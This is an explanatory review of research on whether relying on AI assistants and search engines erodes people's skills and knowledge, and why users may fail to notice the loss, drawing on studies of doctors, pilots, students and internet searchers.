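Workers may also keep some of what they learn from AI. *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* (Tsipursky, 2026) describes a study of 5,172 customer-service agents whose firm introduced an assistant that suggested replies during live conversations. Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more issues per hour on average, and the newer and less skilled agents gained most. When the assistant broke down, agents who had been using it kept part of their improvement. Less experienced agents had also begun to communicate more like the best ones. An outage is only a rough test of how agents perform without the assistant, and the study covered one firm and one type of work. Tsipursky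 suggests that agents learned because they could edit a suggestion and see how the customer reacted, but nobody has tested that explanation directly.

AI can also help people learn mathematics, the subject in which Bastani and colleagues found harm. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* describes an experiment with 274 people. Those who received help written by ChatGPT improved by 17%, compared with 1.85% for those who received no help.

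The results may conflict partly because people learned different amounts without the AI. In Lira and colleagues' experiment, people who practised alone wrote no better the next day than people who had not practised at all. In the experiment with ChatGPT's written help, the group without help barely improved. In both cases, AI had little useful practice to displace. In the other experiments, people working without AI had more to learn from. The Turkish students had a lesson, a textbook and their notes, the programmers had instructions and error messages, and Liu's control group saw the solution to every problem they got wrong. These people were learning from their own attempts, and those who copied answers missed that. This explanation is still a guess because nobody has varied the quality of unaided practice within one experiment, though researchers could easily do so.

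### Losing a skill one already has

Practice also maintains skills. *Is AI making us stupid?* (Cash, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) describes the mental work involved in a skill as necessary to avoid forgetting it. If that is right, even an expert who learned a skill properly should get worse at it after handing the work to AI.

The best-known evidence comes from a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of doctors who perform colonoscopies, examinations of the bowel with a camera. Doctors use them partly to find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. According to Cash and colleagues, the doctors in the study found adenomas in about 28.4% of patients during the three months before an AI detection tool arrived. In the next three months, the tool was available for some examinations, chosen at random. In the examinations without it, the doctors found adenomas in 22.4% of patients. If the two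 groups of patients were alike, then for every 1,000 patients examined without the tool, the doctors missed adenomas in about 60 in whom they would earlier have found one.

The study randomised which of the later examinations used AI, so it allows a fair comparison of examinations with and without AI in those three months. But the evidence of decay comes from comparing examinations without AI before and after the tool arrived, which was not randomised. The later patients may have been younger or healthier, with fewer adenomas to find, or the doctors may have been busier. Without similar hospitals that never got the tool, we cannot know how far detection would have fallen anyway. For this reason Liu and colleagues describe the earlier evidence on deskilling, including this study, as largely correlational. Cash and colleagues write only that the tool "may have led to skill decay".

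Even if the tool did cause the drop, the doctors may not have lost any skill. They kept examining some patients without AI throughout the three months, so they never stopped practising. A doctor who has got used to a tool that marks suspicious spots may search less carefully without it, much as some of Liu's participants stopped trying. That would be just as bad for the patient, but a reminder might fix it within a day, whereas a lost skill would need retraining.

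A stronger study would introduce the tool at randomly chosen hospitals, then compare all the doctors at the same time while they work without AI. Showing each doctor the same recorded examinations before and after the tool's introduction would remove differences between patients. Asking the doctors to estimate their own detection rates would help show whether they realised they were finding less, which the published rates don't measure.

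Conner-Simons's *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* describes an MIT Media Lab study in which 67 people spent four weeks judging whether news headlines with pictures were real. They were 21% more accurate when they could discuss an item with a chatbot. By the fourth week, their accuracy on new items without the chatbot was 15 percentage points lower than before the study began. When asked how they thought they were doing, about a quarter felt they were getting better at spotting fake news.

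The drop is large, but this study, like the colonoscopy study, compares people with their own earlier scores. Harder headlines or boredom in the fourth week could explain some of the drop. A comparison group that judged headlines for a month without a chatbot would show how much. The researchers also classed a fifth of the participants as people who gradually moved from relying on themselves to accepting the AI's guidance. One of them said the chatbots "didn't teach me much" about looking into the context of the images. So some people were mistaken about their progress, while others could describe quite well what they had failed to learn. The remaining three quarters did not report feeling that they had improved, but they did not necessarily know that they had got worse.

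Aviation has dealt with automation for much longer. In a 2014 study by Stephen Casner and colleagues, 16 airline pilots flew a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots could still control the aircraft by hand and scan the instruments fairly well, even when they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of the plane's position without a map display, deciding which navigational step came next and recognising that an instrument had failed. Pilots whose thoughts wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse at these tasks.

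The study did not follow pilots over time, so it can't show how well they once navigated without a map. But it suggests that cognitive skills may be more fragile than manual ones, and reasoning is the part of a job that people now hand to AI. It also suggests that a smooth landing could mislead a pilot into thinking the rest of her flying is equally good.

### Skills and basic abilities

People who worry that AI makes them stupid often fear that their memory or attention is getting worse, not only that they will forget how to solve fractions. Cash and colleagues distinguish skills from basic cognitive abilities. A skill is learned behaviour for carrying out a particular kind of task, such as arithmetic or flying an aeroplane. Basic cognitive abilities are general capacities that all skills draw on, such as selective attention and working memory, which holds information in mind while a person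 uses it. They expect that people who hand a skill over entirely to AI will fail to learn it or gradually lose it, but they think basic abilities are probably safer.

Their main argument comes from research on brain training. People who practise a memory game get better at that game but hardly improve at other tasks that need memory. When training does have wider effects, it seems mostly to help people use their existing capacity more efficiently rather than increase it. If months of deliberate exercise barely change working memory, letting a chatbot write emails is unlikely to change it much either.

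The argument assumes that what is hard to improve is also hard to damage, which is often false. Extra sleep does little for a well-rested person, but too little sleep makes anyone slower. A better reason for optimism is that nobody offloads everything. A programmer who lets AI write all her code still uses working memory when she follows a conversation or cooks dinner, though she may have no other occasion to practise debugging.

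Cash and colleagues acknowledge that basic abilities are not completely fixed, since schooling is associated with modest changes in them. Years of offloading might have effects that short experiments can't detect, and young children might be more vulnerable than adults. No study has yet followed people for long enough to find out.

Persistence is neither a skill in Cash and colleagues' sense nor a basic ability, but Liu and colleagues found signs that it drops within minutes. Cash and colleagues list AI's effect on people's willingness to think as an open question. The answer matters for skills because a person can relearn fractions fairly quickly if she is still willing to try.

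## Why might a person fail to notice the loss?

People have to infer how much they know from signs such as whether they finished a task, how easy it felt, and whether the ideas in it seem to be their own. AI can change all of these signs without changing what people know.

Psychologists have many explanations of overconfidence, most of which predate chatbots, but overconfidence alone is not enough to keep someone from noticing a loss. Clara, in the earlier example, still saw exactly how much she had lost because she overestimated her present ability (P) and what she could have done without AI (Q) by the same amount. An explanation of unnoticed loss has to show why someone would overestimate P or underestimate Q without a matching error in the other.

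### The work continues but the thinking stops

A surgeon who has not operated for two years expects to be rusty, but one who operates every week has no obvious reason to, even if an AI assistant suggests instruments and guides her hand to the right place. Macnamara, Berber and colleagues (2024) argue in *Does using artificial intelligence assistance accelerate skill decay and hinder skill development* that she may be losing her skill anyway.

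Skills fade when people stop using them, and skills that depend mostly on thinking fade more than physical ones. When an AI assistant takes over some of a surgeon's thinking, she stops practising part of her skill even though she keeps operating. Her operations still succeed, and she takes this as evidence that she is as good as ever, although the AI contributed to the results. She may never wonder how well she would choose a technique or find her way around difficult anatomy without it. A radiologist could make the same mistake if she reads as many scans as before but gets worse at telling similar-looking abnormalities apart.

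If this is right, a surgeon who lost skill during a long break would judge her own ability more accurately than one who lost the same amount while working with AI. The loss should also be harder to notice with better tools, because an assistant that hardly ever fails gives its user no occasion to work without it. By contrast, Macnamara and colleagues point out that an autopilot typically disengages when conditions leave its normal range, so pilots sometimes have to find out what they can still do.

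When they wrote, Macnamara and colleagues knew of no research on how AI assistants affect their users' skills, and surgical assistants of this kind were still in development. It is well established that skills fade with disuse, but the idea that people overlook the fading because they are still doing the job is a plausible conjecture. Research on older automation offers some indirect support. Reviews of that research suggest that when people have a lot to do, automation helps them only if it is right at least about 70% of the time. Some people kept relying on systems so inaccurate that they would have done better with none. If people can overlook a problem that is already harming their results, they can presumably overlook a loss of skill that has no effect until the tool is gone.

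### Easy reading feels like knowledge

People tend to treat fluency, the ease with which they take in information, as a sign that they understand it. This is often reasonable, since a doctor finds a medical article easier to read than a lawyer does. But fluency misleads when it comes from the writing rather than the reader's knowledge. AI systems write clear, well-ordered prose on almost any subject, so the councillor's two pages on speed limits read smoothly although she knows little about traffic. She feels she understands the subject, so she doesn't look into it further.

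Research on memory and teaching supports the idea that people can think they know more than they do. *The Flatland Fallacy*, an article on why psychologists prefer simple explanations, cites work by Koriat in which people often felt sure they knew something they had learned earlier but could not recall it accurately. According to *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding*, learners seem especially likely to overestimate their understanding when someone explains something to them.

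The evidence on AI is less direct. Koch describes experiments by Steyvers and colleagues with 301 people, in which longer explanations made people more confident in an AI's answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Those experiments measured trust in the AI, but Koch suggests that people may also become more confident in their own understanding, because they find it hard to tell whether they have understood an explanation or only read a fluent one. An experiment by Li and colleagues, which Koch also describes, comes closer to showing this. People's confidence in their own judgements followed the AI's expressed confidence, and those who had worked with a confident AI remained more confident when they no longer had it. Immediate feedback on their answers reduced the effect but did not remove it.

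A direct test of whether fluency misleads people would give them the same facts in smooth or clumsy prose and ask them to predict their scores on a quiz. If it does, readers of the smooth version will predict higher scores but do no better. Melumad and Yun came fairly close to this in their experiment with identical facts. The summary was presumably easier to read than the websites, yet its readers said they had learned less, perhaps because they were judging by effort. People who judge by effort will tend to underrate what they learned from AI, while those who judge by fluency will tend to overrate it. It is hard to predict which a given person will use.

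### Remembering the AI's idea as one's own

People often remember an idea but forget where it came from, and sometimes conclude they thought of it themselves. Psychologists call this source misattribution. Suppose the councillor takes an argument from her briefing, rewords it for a speech and adds an example from her own street. A month later she remembers working on the argument and takes this as a sign that it was hers. When she judges how well she can analyse a policy without help, she counts the AI's contribution as part of her own ability.

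Editing someone else's idea seems to make people more likely to mistake it for their own. *Plagiarism and unethical practices in literature* summarises experiments by Stark and colleagues (2007) on people who had heard other people's ideas. Those who had improved an idea were more likely than usual to claim it later, while those who had only imagined it were not. They made this mistake even when asked to consider where each idea had come from. People can also misremember what they have done. *Testing the Motor Simulation Account of Source Errors for Actions in Recall* describes experiments in which people claimed to have performed actions that they had only watched someone else perform.

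*The AI Memory Gap* (2025) extends this research to chatbots. In the experiment, 184 people came up with ideas for solving problems and wrote a sentence about each idea, sometimes with a chatbot and sometimes without. A week later, they had to say whether they had produced each idea and each sentence alone or with AI. They were less accurate about work they had done with AI, and least accurate when they had used it for only one of the two steps, such as thinking of an idea alone and then writing it up with the chatbot.

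So people do lose track of what the AI contributed. Lower accuracy alone does not show that they take credit for the AI's ideas, because they could also credit the AI with their own. It also does not show that these mistakes affect how people rate their abilities. *Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Writing* describes how a writer might lose track. Its author usually revises a manuscript about 20 times, and he thinks that if an AI edits between revisions, the writer may gradually come to feel "I wrote this".

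If editing an AI's essay leads people to mistake its ideas for their own, those who copy the essay word for word should make this mistake less often than those who revise it carefully. This would fit the interviews in *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, in which people who had just written with ChatGPT reported little ownership of their essays. The mistake should also become more likely over time, as people forget the chat but remember the idea.

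### Having access feels like having the knowledge

Many couples divide up what they need to remember. One partner knows when the bills are due, and the other knows the way to the in-laws' house. *Transactive Memory in Close Relationships* (Wegner, Raymond and Erber, 1991) calls this a transactive memory. Each person remembers part of the knowledge and knows roughly what the other remembers.

The experimenters tested the idea on 59 dating couples. Some people worked with their partner and others with a stranger from another couple. Each pair studied 64 sentences on subjects such as food, history and television, without talking, and tried to remember the underlined words as a team. The experimenters told some pairs who should remember which subjects and gave the others no assignments. Afterwards, each person wrote down the words they could recall, and the table shows how many words at least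 one member of the pair remembered.

| | Left to themselves | Told who should remember what |
|---|---|---|
| Couples | 31.4 | 23.8 |
| Strangers | 27.6 | 30.1 |

Couples did somewhat better than strangers without instructions about who should remember what, which suggests they already had an unspoken division of labour. The instructions seem to have disrupted it.

The directory should keep people from overrating what they know, because someone who relies on his wife for the bills knows that he doesn't know when they are due. But people sometimes mistake being able to find something out for knowing it, which would explain why they don't notice a gap. *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (Messeri and Crockett, 2024) cites an experiment in which people who learned that scientists understood a phenomenon well rated their own understanding of it higher,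 although nobody had explained it to them. Experiments on internet search, described in the next section, found something similar.

AI might further blur the line between what people know and what they can look up, though this is speculation. A wife who relies on her husband's knowledge is reminded that it is his whenever he takes a moment to answer, is out or has no idea. An AI system answers nearly everything within seconds, so it may give fewer such reminders. If access to AI inflates people's ratings of their own knowledge, those ratings should be too high even for topics they have never asked it about. The fluency of its answers could not explain this, because they would have read none on those topics. The ratings should also fall when people learn that the AI will be unavailable.

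### Nobody asks for an explanation

Most people think they know how a zip works until they have to explain it. The psychologists Rozenblit and Keil named this the illusion of explanatory depth in 2002. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure:

1. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding.
2. They rated how well they understood the workings of 48 items, such as a zip and a can opener.
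3. For four of the items, they wrote a step-by-step explanation in which each step caused the next.
4. They answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, then read an expert's explanation.
5. They rated their understanding again on the same scale.

In several versions of the experiment, people rated their understanding lower after trying to give an explanation. They overrated how well they understood mechanisms more than how well they knew facts, such as capital cities, or procedures, such as cooking pasta. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people confuse knowing how to use a device with knowing how it works. Someone who asks "How does this work?" about a Bluetooth speaker usually wants to connect a phone to it, not learn about radio waves.

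The illusion lasts until the person has to explain something, and AI can make that happen less often. Without AI, the councillor would have had to explain to herself why two studies disagreed before she could write her notes. Now the briefing contains an explanation, and if a colleague emails her a hard question, the AI can answer that too, so she never tries to explain the disagreement herself and finds that she can't. She may well realise that she has forgotten the accident figures and still think she understands why lower limits prevent accidents.

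The illusion of explanatory depth is well established, but people have it with or without AI. If it raises the councillor's opinion of what she knows now and of what she would have known after an evening's search by the same amount, it doesn't hide any loss. It hides a loss only if AI users get fewer chances to find out how little they can explain, and there is much less evidence for that. The remedy may be easy, since the subject of the explanation seems to matter little. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers et al., 2023) found that explaining even an unrelated phenomenon exposes the illusion.

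### Seeing the gap takes the missing knowledge

*Unskilled and Unaware of It* (Kruger and Dunning, 1999) argues that people who lack a skill make mistakes and also lack the knowledge to recognise them. In the paper's example, a writer has to know a grammatical rule to notice that she has broken it. Someone who has lost a skill to AI, or never acquired it, could be in the same position.

In one experiment, 140 students tried ten logic puzzles. A typical puzzle shows four cards, marked A, 7, B and 4, and gives the rule that any card with a vowel on one side has an odd number on the other. The solver has to say which cards must be turned over to check the rule. The answer is A and 4, but many people choose A and 7 and don't notice their mistake. The weakest quarter of the students solved 0.3 puzzles on average but thought they had solved 5.5.

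Half of the students then spent about ten minutes learning how to solve such puzzles, while the others did an unrelated task. Everyone then reviewed their own answers. Among the weakest students, those who had been trained lowered their estimate from 5.3 correct answers to 1.0, while the others raised theirs from 5.8 to 6.3. In a separate experiment on grammar, weak students looked through tests by five other students, some of them much better, and did not lower their opinion of their own.

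#### The statistical objection

Kruger and Dunning's best-known finding is that the lowest scorers overestimate themselves the most, while the highest scorers slightly underestimate themselves. This pattern can appear even if everyone has equally good insight into their own performance. Suppose every student guesses 6 out of 10, whatever their actual score. Those who scored 2 overestimate by 4, and those who scored 9 underestimate by 3. Real guesses are more informative than this, but they are imprecise and tend towards a score somewhat above average, so they produce a weaker version of the same pattern.

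Regression to the mean also contributes to low scorers' apparent overconfidence. The lowest scorers on any test include people who had a bad day, and their self-estimates, which partly reflect how they usually do, will look too high. Kruger and Dunning acknowledged that regression "virtually guarantees" some overestimation at the bottom, but thought it could not explain all of what they saw, particularly the effect of the training. Others, including Magnus and Peresetsky (2022) in *A Statistical Explanation of the Dunning–Kruger Effect*, account for the pattern with statistics.

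McIntosh, Moore and colleagues (2022) separated the two explanations in *Skill and self-knowledge*. They gave 151 people 48 visual reasoning puzzles to measure their skill, then 90 more to measure how well they judged themselves, asking them to rate their confidence from 1 to 4 after each of these. Because the two sets were separate, bad luck on the first could not make people look overconfident on the second.

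The weaker solvers were worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones, but only because they had less information to go on. They used the information they had as well as the stronger solvers did, and they were less confident. McIntosh and colleagues conclude that differences in insight do not cause the Dunning-Kruger pattern.

Kruger and Dunning's basic argument still holds. Someone who can't solve a puzzle usually can't check an answer to it, which McIntosh and colleagues accept and the training experiment illustrates. The popular version, in which incompetent people are especially sure of themselves, does not hold up. AI users who lose a skill should therefore find it harder to spot particular mistakes, but they may not develop an inflated opinion of themselves.

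Losses should stay hidden longest in work where a wrong answer looks just like a right one. A programmer who can no longer write a working program finds out when it crashes, but a radiologist who overlooks a faint shadow sees what looks like a normal scan. Unlike Kruger and Dunning's students, an expert whose skill has faded remembers being good at the job. That memory might help her notice when the work starts to feel harder, or it might lead her to believe she is still good at it.

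### There is nothing to compare with

Someone who forgets a friend's birthday may still remember that she used to know it, but she has no such memory of things she never learned. A councillor who asks an AI instead of spending an evening searching can only imagine what the search would have taught her. The easiest thing to imagine is that she would have ended up knowing about as much as she does now.

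Macnamara and colleagues expect trainees who learn with AI to perform well while "the limits on learning remain hidden until AI assistance is removed". This is the reverse of what psychologists call latent learning, in which someone has learned something that does not yet show in what they do.

If the AI were removed, a trainee would find out her unaided score, but not what she would have scored if she had trained differently. She may decide that the test was hard or that she has no talent for the subject, and end up like Ben in the earlier example. The other explanations mostly involve people overrating what they can do now, but here they underrate what they could have done. This explanation also implies that never-skilling should be harder to notice than deskilling, as Tsim and colleagues suspected.

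The Middlebury trial gives mixed evidence on whether people can imagine how they would have done in a session they did not have. Students who had used AI estimated its effect on their scores quite well, but those who had worked without it were badly wrong. The students with AI may have judged better because they had also studied without it many times before. Children who have used AI for all their schoolwork will not have that experience.

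### How much of this is known to apply to AI

The table shows how well each explanation is supported and whether it would distort people's estimates of their present ability (P) or of what they could have done without AI (Q).

| Explanation | Evidence from general psychology | Evidence from AI use | Likely distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The work continues but the thinking stops | Strong for fading skills, indirect for not noticing | Conjecture | P too high |
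| Easy reading feels like knowledge | Strong | Mixed | P too high |
| The AI's idea seems one's own | Strong | People do confuse sources, but the effect on self-ratings is conjecture | P too high |
| Access feels like possession | Good | Conjecture, by analogy with search engines | P too high |
| Nobody asks for an explanation | Strong | Conjecture | P and Q both too high |
| Seeing the gap takes the missing knowledge | Strong for spotting mistakes, disputed for overconfidence | Conjecture | P too high, if anything |
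| There is nothing to compare with | Mostly an argument from logic | Mixed, from one trial | Q too low |

Several of these causes could act on the same person at once. A student who overrates herself after using a chatbot might have found its answer easy to read, forgotten which ideas were hers, or never had to explain anything. Many tests of overconfidence with AI only compare people's estimates with their scores, so their results cannot be used to distinguish between these causes.

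### Three illusions in science

Scientists have the training and the incentive to look for gaps in their knowledge, but Messeri and Crockett argue that AI can mislead them too. They describe three illusions.

The first reason is the illusion of explanatory depth, applied to research. A scientist who builds an AI model that predicts a phenomenon with 97% accuracy might conclude that she understands the phenomenon, although the model may bear little relation to its causes. People made this mistake long before AI. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* (Shiffrin, Stigler and Keil, 2026) describes how Isaac Newton correctly calculated in the 1690s which of three dice outcomes was most likely, but explained the answer incorrectly. His explanation would have given him wrong answers to slightly different versions of the problem.

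In the illusion of exploratory breadth, scientists believe they are considering every testable hypothesis, when they are considering only those their AI tools can test. Suppose a laboratory wants to know why people give to charity and starts with ten hypotheses. Six concern what people say about themselves, such as whether donors report feeling guilty, and four concern what people do, such as whether they give more when somebody is watching.

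The laboratory starts using language models to simulate people who answer questionnaires. It now needs only an afternoon to test the six hypotheses about what people say, but testing the other four still requires real people and a collection box. After two years it has published hundreds of results, all on the six. New members learn the field from these papers, and eventually nobody thinks of the other four. The group believes it has covered the subject, although it has tested only six of the ten hypotheses. All its results could be correct, so checking the AI's work for errors would not reveal the problem.

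Something like this has already happened without AI. Messeri and Crockett report that when online studies became popular in the social sciences, questionnaires became more common relative to measures of behaviour, because questionnaires are easy to put online.

Most of the explanations above involve misjudgment, but in this illusion the four missing hypotheses do not occur to the scientists at all. This is unawareness in the strict sense that economists and logicians use. Someone could end the illusion by asking "Have you tried watching people?", but that person would have to come from outside the group.

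The illusion of objectivity is the belief that an AI tool has no point of view, or that it can represent every point of view. A journal might use AI to screen submissions because it seems fairer than a human editor. But the tool's ratings still reflect its training data and its developers' choices, so it may rate unusual work lower while the editors assume its ratings are neutral. Messeri and Crockett compare this with the time when most scientists came from similar backgrounds and didn't realise that they shared a particular outlook. They could recognise this only after people from other backgrounds had joined them.

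Psychologists have good evidence for the illusion of explanatory depth. Messeri and Crockett anticipate the illusions of exploratory breadth and objectivity but do not claim to have measured them. They also argue that better AI models will not solve the problem. That seems right for explanatory depth, since a more accurate model gives a scientist even more reason to think she understands. It is less convincing for exploratory breadth, because a tool that can test more kinds of hypotheses leaves fewer out.

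Messeri and Crockett think the risk may be low when scientists use AI for work they could do themselves, such as code they could have written given enough time. If Macnamara and colleagues are right, those scientists may gradually lose the ability that keeps the risk low. A scientist who lets AI write all her code for five years may still believe she could write it herself and have no recent experience to check that belief against.

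## What had research on internet search already shown?

Psychologists began studying how search engines affect memory more than ten years before ChatGPT appeared. In 2011, Betsy Sparrow, Jenny Liu and Daniel Wegner published four experiments in *Science*. Wegner had earlier studied transactive memory in couples, and the three suspected that people treat the internet much as they treat a partner who remembers things for them.

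In the first experiment, people answered easy and hard trivia questions, then named the colours in which words appeared on a screen. People take longer to name the colour of a word that is already on their mind. The participants were slower to name the colours of computer words such as "Google", especially after hard questions, which suggested that being stumped made them think of looking things up.

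The other three experiments tested memory. Participants read trivia statements, for example that an ostrich's eye is bigger than its brain, and typed them into a computer. Some believed the computer would save the statements, and others believed it would erase them. Those who expected the statements to be erased remembered more of them. Being told to memorise the statements made no significant difference. In the last experiment, participants saw a message after each statement saying which folder the computer had put it in. The folders had bland names such as "facts" or "items", but participants remembered them better than the statements.

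This tendency to forget what people expect to find again became known as the Google effect, although The Hechinger Report notes that participants in these experiments did not search Google.

In 2018 Camerer and colleagues repeated 21 social science experiments from *Nature* and *Science*. The colour-naming task by Sparrow and colleagues was among those that failed to replicate. A later replication, *No conclusive evidence that difficult general knowledge questions cause a "Google Stroop effect"* (2020), followed the original team's advice for improving the task and still did not find the effect. So there is little reason to believe that hard questions make people think of computers, but this doesn't count against the memory experiments.

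The Hechinger Report describes a 2018 conference where researchers reported repeatedly failing to find that people remember erased information better than saved information. In 2021, Schooler and Storm did find the effect after adding a practice quiz in which participants could open the saved file and see that it worked. People apparently stop memorising only once they have learned to trust the place where the information is stored. Anyone who uses a search engine or a chatbot every day has had plenty of this kind of practice.

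The memory experiments therefore support a modest version of the claim that people lose knowledge. They don't show whether people notice this loss, because Sparrow and colleagues did not ask participants how much they thought they would remember. Someone who doesn't memorise a fact because it is in a file may know they haven't memorised it.

### Rating topics they had not looked up

Matthew Fisher, Mariel Goddu and Frank Keil took up the question of awareness in 2015, with nine experiments. Fisher describes the basic procedure:

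1. Everyone considered questions such as why the moon has phases and how a zip works.
2. Half of the participants looked up the answers online. The other half received the answers they would have found by searching.
3. Everyone then rated how well they could explain completely unrelated topics without using any outside resources.

The people who had searched gave themselves higher ratings.

Asking about unrelated topics was clever because it ruled out the possibility that searchers rated themselves higher because they had learned more. If the researchers had asked people how well they could explain a zip, the searchers might have picked up something extra, or remembered the answer better for having found it themselves, and their greater confidence would have been justified. But reading about zips doesn't teach anyone how tornadoes form. Since the researchers chose at random who searched,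 the two groups should on average have known the same amount about tornadoes, and any difference in their ratings has to come from something other than knowledge.

Giving both groups the same answers also rules out that searchers felt cleverer because they had read better material. People still rated their own knowledge higher after searches that turned up nothing helpful, which Fisher and his co-authors used to test whether the small success of finding an answer was making people confident. Fisher concluded that the act of searching inflates the ratings, whatever people learn from it.

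Mattes and Pieschl (2022) point out in *An Alignment of Standards Enhances Metacognitive Judgment Accuracy in Explanatory Knowledge Tasks* that nobody in the 2015 experiments had to give the explanations they had rated. The results show that searching changes people's ratings when their knowledge has stayed the same, but they don't show how accurate either group's ratings were. Most people badly overrate their explanations, so it is unlikely that the non-searchers were too modest and the searchers about right, but these experiments alone can't rule that out.

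They also involved no loss. A participant who searched for how zips work could explain tornadoes just as well as before, so in the notation used earlier, C and U were equal and only P went up. The result is therefore evidence for a mechanism that could hide a loss if there were one. Whether it would hide the loss also depends on Q, which a general feeling of being knowledgeable might raise as well.

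### What inflates the ratings?

Eliseev and Marsh (2023), in *Understanding why searching the internet inflates confidence in explanatory ability*, replicated the effect and looked for its cause in four experiments. People who searched for explanations again rated their ability to explain higher than people who only read the same explanations. Two of the experiments showed that pictures did not cause the effect, though web pages often have them and they might make a topic feel easier.

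In the last experiment, some participants didn't search but saw a list of search results with short previews before reading the explanations. They were as confident as those who had searched. Eliseev and Marsh suggest that the previews make the text seem familiar when people get to it, so someone who reads two lines about cloud cover and then opens the page feels they already knew what it says.

This account differs from Fisher's, in which searching itself causes the effect. The list of hits produced the full effect without a search, which favours Eliseev and Marsh. A search that fails to answer the question still usually produces a screen of results, so their account could also cover some of Fisher's unsuccessful searches. It has more difficulty explaining the effect on unrelated topics. Familiarity with a page about the moon explains why someone feels she understands the moon, but something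 more is needed to explain why that feeling extends to tornadoes.

Eliseev's (2022) nine-experiment dissertation, *Searching for Information in the Digital Age*, found that searching can also make people less confident. This happened when they looked up translations online and when they solved word-search puzzles before judging whether they knew some definitions. Both tasks felt awkward. If searching by itself raised confidence, it should have done so here too. The results fit better with the idea that people judge their knowledge by how easy a task feels. However, Flanagin and Lew (2022) tested this feeling of ease, or fluency, as a cause in three studies and found only qualified support for it.

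Mattes and Pieschl proposed another cause, that participants and researchers may mean different things by a good explanation. They had 166 people write answers to four questions each, two with the internet and two without. Before and after each answer, people said how confident they were that it was good. They used their own idea of "good" for the first two questions, and for the other two they had the scoring guide that independent raters later used to mark the answers.

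Without the guide, people about to use the internet overestimated their answers by 0.60 points on a seven-point scale, compared with 0.25 points for people about to answer from memory. The difference is small and is statistically significant at the usual 5% level only on a one-sided test. With the guide, people who used the internet judged their answers fairly accurately.

Part of what looks like overconfidence may therefore be a disagreement about what makes a good explanation. But this explains the 2015 result less well than it seems to, because loose standards would raise everyone's ratings, whether or not they had searched, and Mattes and Pieschl found no sign that the guide helped one condition more than the other. Their internet users were also judging answers they wrote with the internet open, whereas Fisher, Goddu and Keil had asked what people could explain without it.

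### Taking Google's score for one's own

Adrian Ward, of the University of Texas at Austin, used a more concrete measure in a series of eight studies published in 2021. In one, people took a general knowledge test with or without Google. According to Texas McCombs' *We're Not as Smart as Google Makes Us Think We Are*, Ward then told them they would take a second test without outside sources and asked how many questions they would get right. Those who had used Google predicted significantly higher scores. Reynolds (2021) reports in *We mistake information we've googled for our own knowledge* that they did no better on the test than the others.

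A predicted score is easier to interpret than a rating. Much of the other work in this area uses a questionnaire on "cognitive self-esteem", which covers how well people think, remember and find information. In *Modeling Changes in Individuals' Cognitive Self-Esteem*, Akgun and Toker (2025) found that 164 students rated themselves higher on this measure when they had access to search tools. Some of that increase may be correct, because students really are better at finding information when they have Google. Ward's participants, however, made incorrect predictions about a test on which Google could not help them.

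People may make this mistake because they have just got nearly everything right and predict another high score without thinking about where the answers came from. Ward's experiment with a slowed-down Google counts against this explanation. When results took 25 seconds to appear, people were no more confident in their own knowledge than people who had no Google. Presumably they got about as many questions right as users of ordinary Google, so a high score can't fully explain the mistake. The 25-second wait gives people time to search their own memory and find nothing there, while ordinary Google answers before they can do so.

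Ward also tested whether people remember where an answer came from. Participants answered 50 questions using either Google or Wikipedia. They then saw 70 questions, 20 of them new, and said whether they had answered each from their own knowledge or from the internet. PsyPost's *people attribute information they found online to their own memory* reports that Google users were less accurate and more often credited their own knowledge for answers they had found online. Both groups had used the internet, so the difference must lie in how the two sites deliver information. A Wikipedia user has to open an article and find the answer in it, which probably leaves a clearer memory of having looked it up.

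None of this shows that anyone knew less because of Google. In Ward's prediction experiment, the two groups did about equally well on the second test.

### Learning less and feeling just as sure

*Information without knowledge* (Fisher, Smiley and Grillo, 2021) measured learning and confidence in the same people. In five experiments, participants studied for a quiz. Some had to find the material with a search engine, and others received it directly. A searcher might have to find a particular page about autism treatment options on the American Psychological Association's website, read it, and paste in its address to prove it was the right one. All participants knew which information the quiz would cover. They also knew they could not use outside sources during the quiz, according to SMU Cox's *Internet Learning* (2019), which describes an earlier version of the research with four experiments.

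The searchers did worse on the quiz but were as confident as the others that they had mastered the material, and in some of the experiments they were more confident.

The researchers gave some people a link straight to the right page, to test whether web pages are harder to study than plain text on a screen. These people also did better than those who had searched for the page, so the cause must be something about searching.

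The cause is less clear. In two of the experiments, the searchers spent less time studying, perhaps because they felt ready sooner. If so, the two claims in this report's title question would be connected, because overrating what they knew would lead people to learn less. But SMU Cox says that study time doesn't account for the whole effect. Fisher and colleagues think that searching reminds people how easily they could find the information again, so they store less of it, as Sparrow's participants did with statements they thought the computer had saved. Eliseev's dissertation, which found that looking up translations interfered with learning them, suggests that typing queries and scanning results may simply distract people from the material.

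This study comes closest, of all the research on search engines, to showing an unnoticed loss. Sparrow and colleagues measured memory but not confidence, and the 2015 experiments measured confidence when there was no loss to notice. In this study, the searchers' quiz score gives U, and the score of the people who received the text gives an estimate of C. C was higher than U, but the searchers' confidence did not reflect the difference.

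No searcher was asked how well she would have done if she had been handed the page, so Q is still missing. She might have been as confident as the other group and still have thought that reading the page straight through would have worked better. That seems doubtful, because people tend to think they learn more from what they find out for themselves. The Hechinger Report describes related experiments in which people remembered more if they tried to answer a question before googling it, yet four out of five preferred to google first. That preference doesn't help much in deciding, because some of them may not have known that they would remember less, and others may not have cared.

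### From lists of links to written answers

AI does not necessarily amplify the effects that search engines have on people. In the experiment by Fisher, Smiley and Grillo, people who received a ready-made text learned more than people who used a search engine. A councillor who receives a two-page briefing from an AI is more like the people who received the text. Taken at face value, the result predicts that she would learn more from the briefing than from an evening of searching.

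Melumad and Yun found roughly the opposite. Their participants wrote thinner advice after reading an AI summary than after using Google. The two results are compatible. Fisher and colleagues sent every searcher to one particular page, so searching took effort but could not add information, whereas someone who searches freely reads several different pages. Fisher's participants also knew that a quiz was coming, so they had a reason to read closely that the councillor may not have.

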